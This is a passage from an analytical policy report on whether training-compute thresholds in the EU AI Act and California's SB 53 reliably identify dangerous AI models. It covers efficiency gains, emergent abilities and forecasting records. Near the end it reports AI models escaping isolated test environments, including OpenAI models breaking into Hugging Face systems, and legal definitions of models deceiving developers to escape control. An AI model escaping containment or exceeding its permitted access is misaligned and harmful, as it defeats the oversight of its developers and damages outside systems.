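| *The Price of Progress* | Falling prices of open models | 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on many estimates | 10× | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | Most efficient model at each level | 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 |

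These methods measure somewhat different things, and the appropriate rate depends on the rule. A regulator looking for the most advanced models needs to know how efficient the leading developers are. The higher figures are more relevant to a treaty that bans large runs, because it has to account for the most efficient developer anywhere. If efficiency rose 60-fold a year, a ban on runs above 10^24 operations would stop working within months.

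### What the total leaves out

Counting the operations is a fairly small source of error. Erben and colleagues estimated training compute for 23 models in two ways, from parameters and tokens and from chips and time, and the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Deciding which operations to include can matter far more.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher", is one difficult case. The student often copies the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than ordinary text, where only the token that came next is shown. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. Suppose a teacher takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train and a student takes 5 × 10^24. If only the student's own run counts, the student is below the European threshold,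 even though much of its capability came from a model well above that threshold.

Synthetic data, training material generated by a model, raises a similar problem. In a 2025 article with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the data, but phi-4's total would not normally include the compute used to train GPT-4o. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and knowledge gained from other models may explain some of that advantage.

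Erben and colleagues would count all computation that updates the model's parameters or produces training material suited to the model's current state. Their example of the latter is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from the move took about 10^11. A total without the self-play would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

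The same rule would leave out a standard synthetic dataset that many developers could reuse, whereas the Commission's guidelines count synthetic data that a developer generates privately. Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, are another unclear case. Training one can take a lot of compute, and its quality affects what the main model learns, but the reward model's parameters are not part of the finished product.

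Even a total that includes every stage of training counts each operation equally. OpenAI probably built o1 by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. Epoch AI says this likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI thinks using the same extra compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

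A model can also improve without further training. According to Epoch AI, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a single enhancement after pre-training, such as better prompting or access to tools, usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. A developer could release a model below a compute threshold and later add a web browser and a programming environment, which could make it as capable at some tasks as a model above the threshold.

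Training compute doesn't include inference compute, which can partly replace it. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones measured this trade-off in programs that play Hex, a board game. A program could match one trained with ten times as much compute by searching about 15 times as much during play.

The figures for language models are rougher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the new post-training methods does as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and the old methods, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. The saving varies by benchmark, and users pay for part of it through longer, more expensive answers.

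A small training total no longer guarantees a weak system, because extra compute at inference can improve its results. But extra inference is expensive to provide to millions of people, and it helps most with problems where the model can identify a good answer. It is most worrying when an attacker needs only one success and could spend heavily on a single problem.

### Whether the largest runs still reach new capabilities first

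In response to the problem of algorithmic progress, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that better methods let more developers reach a given capability, but also let the developers with the most compute reach capabilities that nobody had before. If everyone's methods become three times as efficient, a company with a hundred times its rival's compute keeps the same relative advantage. New dangers should therefore appear first in the largest training runs, and a regulator who watches those runs will learn about the dangers before they spread.

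Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to save compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best algorithms work better at larger scales, which would mean that large developers benefit more from them than small developers do. Distillation needs a capable teacher model, so it mostly helps other models catch up.

The leading models of 2025 did not fit the simple argument that more training compute makes a model more capable. GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, which OpenAI released about six months later, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was also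 very large and did not clearly beat its best competitors.

Epoch AI found that most of the models that led in performance in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year. Three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 6 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 could still have covered these models, but one of 10^26 would have excluded them, including some with new reasoning abilities.

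Epoch AI saw this as a temporary departure from the trend. OpenAI had found a way to improve models through post-training that took little compute, but did not yet have the data, time or experience to use it on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every few months. It could not keep growing that fast for much more than a year, because by then it would make up most of the total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. As reasoning training becomes a larger share of the total, a compute count that includes post-training should also become harder to evade than one that covers only pre-training.

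The evidence better fits a weaker version of the argument, that new capabilities appear first at the companies with the most compute, though not necessarily in their largest runs. Developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was running more experiments. Its spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. This supports regulating companies by their spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, at least as much as it supports a threshold on each model.

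Even if the largest developers reach a dangerous capability first, the warning may be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models that could run on a personal computer were less than a year behind the frontier. A regulator who discovered a dangerous capability in a leading model would then have months to prepare before people could use a similar capability without restrictions. That time is useful for fixing vulnerable software or improving screening of synthetic DNA orders, but a compute threshold would do little to stop the capability from spreading.

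### Data that would settle the question

Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty by reporting separate compute figures for each leading model's pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any teacher model. Outsiders currently have to estimate these numbers, and as the case of GPT-4.5 shows, their estimates can differ enough to change a study's conclusion. Companies could report the actual figures to a regulator in confidence. They would also need to include models below the threshold, because a regulator that sees only the models above it cannot tell what it has missed.

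With those records, a regulator could test the filter by listing the first few models to show each dangerous ability and checking where they ranked by training compute at the time. Erben and colleagues suggest using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If almost every new dangerous ability first appeared among the 20 models with the most compute, the filter would work even if compute explained only a third of the variation in test scores. Several first appearances outside that group would be strong evidence against the filter, even if the overall correlation were high.

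Measuring algorithmic progress requires controlled experiments. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) provides a set of models trained with the same architecture and method, so that researchers can compare datasets at equal compute. It also shows how comparisons of released models can mislead. EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, did worse than several reference models trained with less compute. Because it was weak for its compute, a line drawn from it to a larger model in the same family could overstate the benefit of scale.

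Such experiments would have to be much larger than Gundlach and colleagues' to show whether those results hold at 10^23 operations and above, and they would also have to cover data and post-training. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities enforcing the AI Act could fund targeted studies of this kind, which are too expensive for most researchers. Testers could also run each model with several inference budgets, with and without tools, and publish all the results. Regulators could then see how much extra inference a model below a threshold needs to match one above it.

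## Whether a particular capability can be forecast before training

Better records would show how closely compute has tracked capability in existing models. A rule that applies before training raises the harder question of whether the next model will be able to do a particular thing, such as break into a power company's network. Developers can forecast a model's loss well, but predicting specific abilities from that loss has proved much harder.

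### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known attempt is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was highly accurate.

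OpenAI also tried to forecast how well GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. Before training finished, it registered predictions of the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. It based these predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

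This method only works if every small model solves a problem at least once in a large number of attempts. If a small model never succeeds, its true pass rate could be one in ten thousand or one in a trillion, and the two rates lead to very different forecasts. Regulators worried about a new dangerous capability usually face this problem, because smaller models don't yet show that capability.

The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible given the odds, even when the bettor was unlucky. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still. GPT-4 did better instead, and OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

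### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

| Task | First model to do clearly better than chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
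|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| MMLU, the test of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering truthfully when a question invites a common error | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last task also shows how experts can misread a flat result. When the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance by using more compute, without the major changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

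Wei and colleagues wrote that better data or methods might produce the same ability with less compute. In one family of models, for example, training on written instructions hurt performance at up to 7 × 10^21 operations of training compute and improved it at 10^23. Soon afterwards, other researchers got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability p^10.

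| Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises steadily from 70% to 95%, its success rate on a whole ten-step task rises from about 3% to 60%. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets each step right half the time will probably score zero on 100 such tasks and appear to have no ability.

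Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. They also made a family of image-processing networks, whose errors shrank smoothly with size, seem to gain an ability suddenly by counting only images reproduced within a chosen margin of error.

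### What the scoring argument leaves standing

If this explanation is right, a tester who scores each step could predict a jump. But the jump in usable ability would still happen, and all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for many dangers. For example, someone trying to make a pathogen gains little from instructions that are right at nine steps out of ten. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail measure but gradual under a finer one. For a regulator, it matters more whether anyone had chosen the finer measure beforehand.

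The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 5% of the time at the tenth. Its average success rate per step is about 90%, so the formula gives a 33% chance of completing the task. The true chance is under 5%, and it will stay low until the model improves at the tenth step.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and found it incomplete. On six emergent tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores were still flat, but this improvement did not show at what scale the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appeared to be products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

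Some jumps in performance remain even with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test over the course of training. Performance rose sharply only once pre-training loss had fallen below a certain point, even when the researchers measured the probability models assigned to the right answer instead of counting right answers.

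Chance may explain other jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets, for example, the starting values of the parameters. At many sizes the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

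In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of sudden gains in ability, using ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different moment in each run. All the models with at least 160 million parameters gained it, but some of the smaller ones never did. The ability appeared at the same time as a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version showed most of the ability.

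This is good evidence about what happens in a jump, but it is not a forecast, because the patterns came from the later version. Both studies also used models far smaller than frontier models. No developer can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times, so nobody knows how much luck matters at that scale.

### How accurate the prediction methods are

Researchers often forecast a score in two steps. They use a scaling law to predict the loss, then a second fitted curve to convert the loss into a score. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a common form of the second curve:

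accuracy = d + a / (1 + e^(−b(L₀ − L)))

L is the loss, d is the score from guessing, and a is the most a model can gain above that. L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half that gain, and b determines how steeply the score rises.

L₀ is hard to find before scores begin to rise. On a four-option multiple-choice test where d is 25%, a is 70% and b is 50, a model with a loss of 1.99, like Gopher's, should score 25.8% if L₀ is 1.90 and 25.1% if L₀ is 1.85. That difference is too small for an ordinary test to detect. At a loss of 1.86, which the Chinchilla law predicts for ten times Chinchilla's compute, the predicted scores are 87% and 51% respectively.

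Converting probabilities into scores also loses information. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it might write next. On one set of science questions, this measure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they counted only the probabilities of the listed options, and it was lower still for accuracy.

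Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because a researcher has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as the probability of the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and each of three wrong answers 1%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 10% but one of the wrong answers 12%, so it gets the question wrong. The smoother scoring rule that removed some of the jumps in the 2023 study did not solve this problem, so a smooth curve can still be hard to extend.

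Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often the trends are regular enough to use for forecasting. Scores improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%) of 46 tasks from an earlier study. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. The trend also depended on the details of the experiment. On a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models improved steadily and another's did not, although both had trained on the same text. The data came from only two projects, so the 39% may not hold for other sets of tasks. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might eventually make such forecasts reliable.

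Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted capabilities more accurately from a model's scores on standard benchmarks than from its compute. They collected 77 models from 21 families and summarised each model's scores in three numbers, the first of which resembles a general factor. They fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, and tested them on the 30 larger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the curves predicted where stronger models would begin to succeed, with much smaller errors than predictions from compute. In May 2024 they also published predictions for models that did not exist yet, and these held up for 20 models released by September.

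But this forecast requires the new model's benchmark scores, which a developer would have to estimate from smaller models before training. Ruan and colleagues found that such estimates are reasonable within a model family, where compute explained over 90% of the variation in the first of the three numbers. The estimates are less reasonable when the developer has changed its methods.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) reduced the errors further in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* by training a neural network to extend the learning curves of other models. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for conventional fitted curves. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. Because the method extends a series of earlier results, it is better suited to forecasting partway through a training run than before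 one. The error on a single task can also be much larger than the average.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* also tested whether its upper limits on scores still hold as methods change. The researchers set each limit so that only 2% of models should exceed it, then checked the limits against models released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of models above the limit was within two percentage points of 2%. On hard mathematics problems, the limit kept rising. The average error in the share of models above the limit was 2.2 points when the limits took compute into account and 3.6 points for a single limit that ignored it, a smaller improvement than one might expect.

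Forecasts work best within a model family partly because its members usually learn from similar data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities if they were trained on the same mix of data, even when their architectures differ. A developer that improves its data therefore changes the relationship between loss and ability that its forecasts relied on.

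### How published forecasts have turned out

Those studies mostly tested their methods on results that already existed. Forecasts published before the results were known have a mixed record, and several of the best known were far too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but Google's Minerva solved 50.3%. They expected a top score of 57% on MMLU, and the best model reached 67.5%.

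People with good forecasting records have also underestimated progress on specific feats. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, but forecasters in Steinhardt's contest underestimated progress too.

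In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts by fitting curves instead of relying on judgement. They first tested six methods on past results from 38 models. The typical error for the best models of each period ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. The two most accurate methods used a model's release date to predict a measure of its general ability, then used that measure to predict its results. Release date reflects both growing compute and improving techniques.

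In February 2025 they used one of these methods to forecast scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they predicted 87% for the best systems and 54% for models with a simple harness. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9%, and about 74% with a minimal harness. The forecast for the best systems was fairly close, but the one for models with a simple harness was about 20 points too low. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they predicted 66% for the best systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 76.5% by September 2025, though with ten attempts at each challenge.

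Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method left out the new reasoning models, so progress might be faster than they forecast. They also reported wide uncertainty on some questions. Their best guess for when AI systems would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, was December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a regulator to plan much around.

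### Arguments that prediction is impossible in principle

Two theoretical arguments suggest that better forecasting methods could never be enough. One rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

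No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print the recipe for a certain poison. If one existed, somebody could take any program, remove its output, and add an instruction to print the recipe once it finishes. The checker's result would then show whether the original program ever finishes, and Turing's 1936 proof rules out a method that can determine this for every program.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that is always right about every possible program, but people can still learn about one particular program, or be right 95% of the time. The theorem also applies to accounting software, which companies test and rely on every day. A language model is simpler than the programs in the proof in one respect: it always stops, because it does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and a developer can cap the number of tokens. A tester could therefore try every input in theory,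 but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible inputs of just 100 tokens, so testers have to take samples. A sample gives a good estimate of how often a model succeeds at a kind of task, but it can miss rare inputs that produce unusual behaviour.

The other argument comes from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI safety. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that people cannot consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. If people could make such predictions, they could choose the same actions themselves, and the system would not be smarter than they are.

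Forecasting a capability means estimating whether a model will succeed at a task, which doesn't require predicting how. Similarly, a player who could predict every move of a strong chess program could play as well as the program, but an ordinary player can predict with great confidence that it will win. Chess ratings can be used to quantify such predictions, since a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance.

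His argument is more troubling for test design, because a danger nobody has thought of has no test, and so no score to forecast.

### What a threshold needs from a forecast

Forecasts have worked best when they predict an average over many problems, when the new model is built much like the ones used to fit the curve, and when weaker models already had the ability to some degree. A threshold for a dangerous capability usually concerns one ability that no earlier model has shown. By the time a model has that ability, the developer may have changed the data, the post-training and the amount of compute used at inference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite cases where step-by-step reasoning let models do tasks on which greater size alone had stopped helping. A forecast based only on pre-training would have missed these abilities.

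Even a fairly good forecast can leave a decision unclear when the expected score is close to the threshold. Suppose a law sets the threshold at 50% on some test and a developer forecasts that its next model will score 40%. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are typically 8 points, as with Pimpale and colleagues' best method, the model has about an 11% chance of crossing the threshold. If they are typically 20 points, as with the worst method, the chance is about 31%. A law could require extra safeguards during training whenever this chance exceeded, say, 5%. Developers with poor forecasts would then have stricter duties, which would give them a reason to improve their forecasts but also to understate their errors, so the regulator would need to judge accuracy from past forecasts.

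Better tests would improve forecasts the most. If testers split a dangerous task into steps and scored each one, small models would score above zero, and developers could extrapolate from those scores. The steps would have to include the hardest one, and testers would still need to check how well success at the steps predicts success at the whole task. Developers could also train several small models with different random seeds to learn whether an ability arrives reliably or by luck. They could then give separate forecasts for different amounts of post-training and inference compute.

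Someone also has to track how accurate the forecasts are. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal. A regulator could require developers to do the same for dangerous capabilities, in confidence if necessary, and compare each forecast with the test results after training. After a few dozen comparisons, the regulator would know how often results had fallen outside the predicted range and could choose a safety margin accordingly.

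## What has happened to compute thresholds written into law

Legislators who set compute thresholds are also making forecasts, which anyone can check against the models trained since. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is about as capable as the most advanced ones. In SB 53, California's legislators assumed that frontier models would use more than 10^26 operations.

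A compute threshold can err by covering harmless models or by missing dangerous ones. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but covers more harmless ones, and a higher one does the reverse. Only a better measure would reduce both errors.

### Where known models fall

| Training compute (FLOP) | Examples |
|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | DeepSeek-V2 (1.0 × 10^24), DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24), Llama 3-70B (7.9 × 10^24) |
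| 10^25 to 10^26 | Mistral Large (1.1 × 10^25), GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) |
| Above 10^26 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Grok 4 |

Most of these placements are based on Epoch AI's estimates. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, using the 37 billion active parameters (N) and 14.8 trillion tokens (D) that its developer reported.

Both errors are visible around the European threshold. DeepSeek-V2 did better than Mistral Large on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, yet only Mistral Large is above 10^25. Neither model would concern a regulator today. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, is a more serious case. When DeepSeek released it in January 2025, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming. R1 therefore arguably had what the AI Act calls high-impact capabilities, although V3's training took only a third of the compute at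 which the Act presumes them. The European Commission can designate such a model individually once someone has noticed it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking about 18 models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations, three of them above 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The true number is probably higher, because companies rarely publish their compute and some models' compute is hard to estimate. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 by June 2025 in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025), including some it believed, but had not confirmed, were above the threshold.

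All three models above the 10^26 threshold came out in 2025. The first, xAI's Grok 3, appeared four weeks after President Trump revoked the executive order that had introduced the threshold. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only those three models and their two developers, xAI and OpenAI.

Yet neither company made the model that most alarmed the US government in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic restricted its release in April, after it had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered reviewing advanced models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary scheme and barred people without US citizenship from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Officials were reacting to an ability the model had shown, not to a compute threshold. Either Mythos was above the 10^26 threshold and missing from Epoch AI's list, or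 a model below the threshold had this kind of ability.

### How many models the European threshold will cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. Their 90% intervals were 103 to 306 models for the lower threshold and 45 to 148 for the higher. They expected the number of newly covered models to rise every year.

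The forecast for 10^25 is still plausible. Starting from 18 models in May 2026, developers would have to add about 33 a year to reach the bottom of the range, or fewer if the true starting number is higher. The forecast for 10^26 looks less plausible. The count would have to rise from three models in May 2026 to 45 in about two and a half years, and Anthropic has now reported that most of its recent models did not need that much compute.

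Whether 100 covered models would be too many depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against tying it to one level of capability, because better algorithms keep changing how much compute that level requires. By that standard, a threshold of 10^25 covers about the right number of models in CSIS's count, but in Epoch AI's longer list it already covered too many in 2025.

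Erben and colleagues therefore propose regular reviews of the threshold, with regulators and expert groups assessing it in between. They say science alone cannot determine when to change it, because the Commission has to decide which models it wants to cover. They doubt that any technical advice will last long, and write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared.

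A formula could replace some of this judgement. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and found that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But such a threshold rises whenever somebody trains a model with more compute than any before it. If the largest run reached 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and a regulator could miss more efficient developers who produced equally capable models with much less compute.

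The number of covered models also depends on what counts as a new model. Erben and colleagues note that companies now update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified version. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model. A long series of updates can therefore push a model over the threshold after its release.

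Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could use more compute than the Act's threshold to modify that model and still not take on a provider's duties. The rule protects small firms that adapt large models, but it looks generous now that a modest amount of post-training can add so much capability.

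The European figure was still 10^25 when CSIS finished its comparison in June 2026.

### Claude models below the Californian threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less than 10^26. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). AI companies usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish said that publishing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but that the matter was too important to withhold them.

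McCandlish said people outside the company had generally overestimated its compute. He thinks compute is a less accurate guide to frontier progress than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects AI systems to take over more of the algorithm research, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

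The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A total for pre-training alone would have been a poor guide to models that gain much of their ability in later stages of training.

One participant in that discussion, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now suspects the true figure was about a quarter of that. Training compute is hard to estimate partly because chips can calculate with numbers of different precision. Nesov notes that NVIDIA's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an outsider who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can still be wrong by a factor of four. SB 53 counts every operation equally, so a developer could cross its threshold by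 switching to less precise arithmetic on the same chips.

Anthropic has not said which of its models are above the threshold. Nesov guesses that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 operations, as Opus 5.5 probably did, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If so, the company's strongest models were above the threshold, which would fit the claim that the largest training runs reach new capabilities first. But the threshold would not cover a group of highly capable models just behind them.

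Training one very large model does not make a company's smaller models subject to SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have covered more of them, but legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. One of the changes was to leave out models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Even if Anthropic counts as a frontier developer because of Mythos, the law's requirements for new models do not apply to a Claude model trained with, say, 7 × 10^25 operations. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had warned of this gap in 2025, using OpenAI's o1-mini as an example.

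McCandlish also argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, according to a hearing paper from the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic does not have other developers' training figures, so only OpenAI could confirm that the threshold left the incident out.

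A lower threshold might not have been enough. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come about. The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody may fall outside that definition whatever the model's size. To be sure of covering the next such case, legislators would have to change the definition of an incident as well as the compute threshold.

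### California's two reviews

California was already reconsidering its law. On 18 November the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Newsom had ordered. Outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on it. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

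The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, rather than let each company write its own. Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as at deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

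These recommendations depend less on a single compute figure than SB 53 does. Baseline standards for every company would apply no matter how efficiently a developer uses compute. An emergency order is based on what a model is doing, and a cap on recursive self-improvement requires some measure of how much research AI is doing. But independent testing throughout training is expensive, so legislators still have to decide which developers must pay for it.

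The first annual review of SB 53's definitions is separate and is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments for it until 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before McCandlish's disclosure, which bears directly on the figure under review. The department can still consider later evidence, because the law requires it to assess recent developments.

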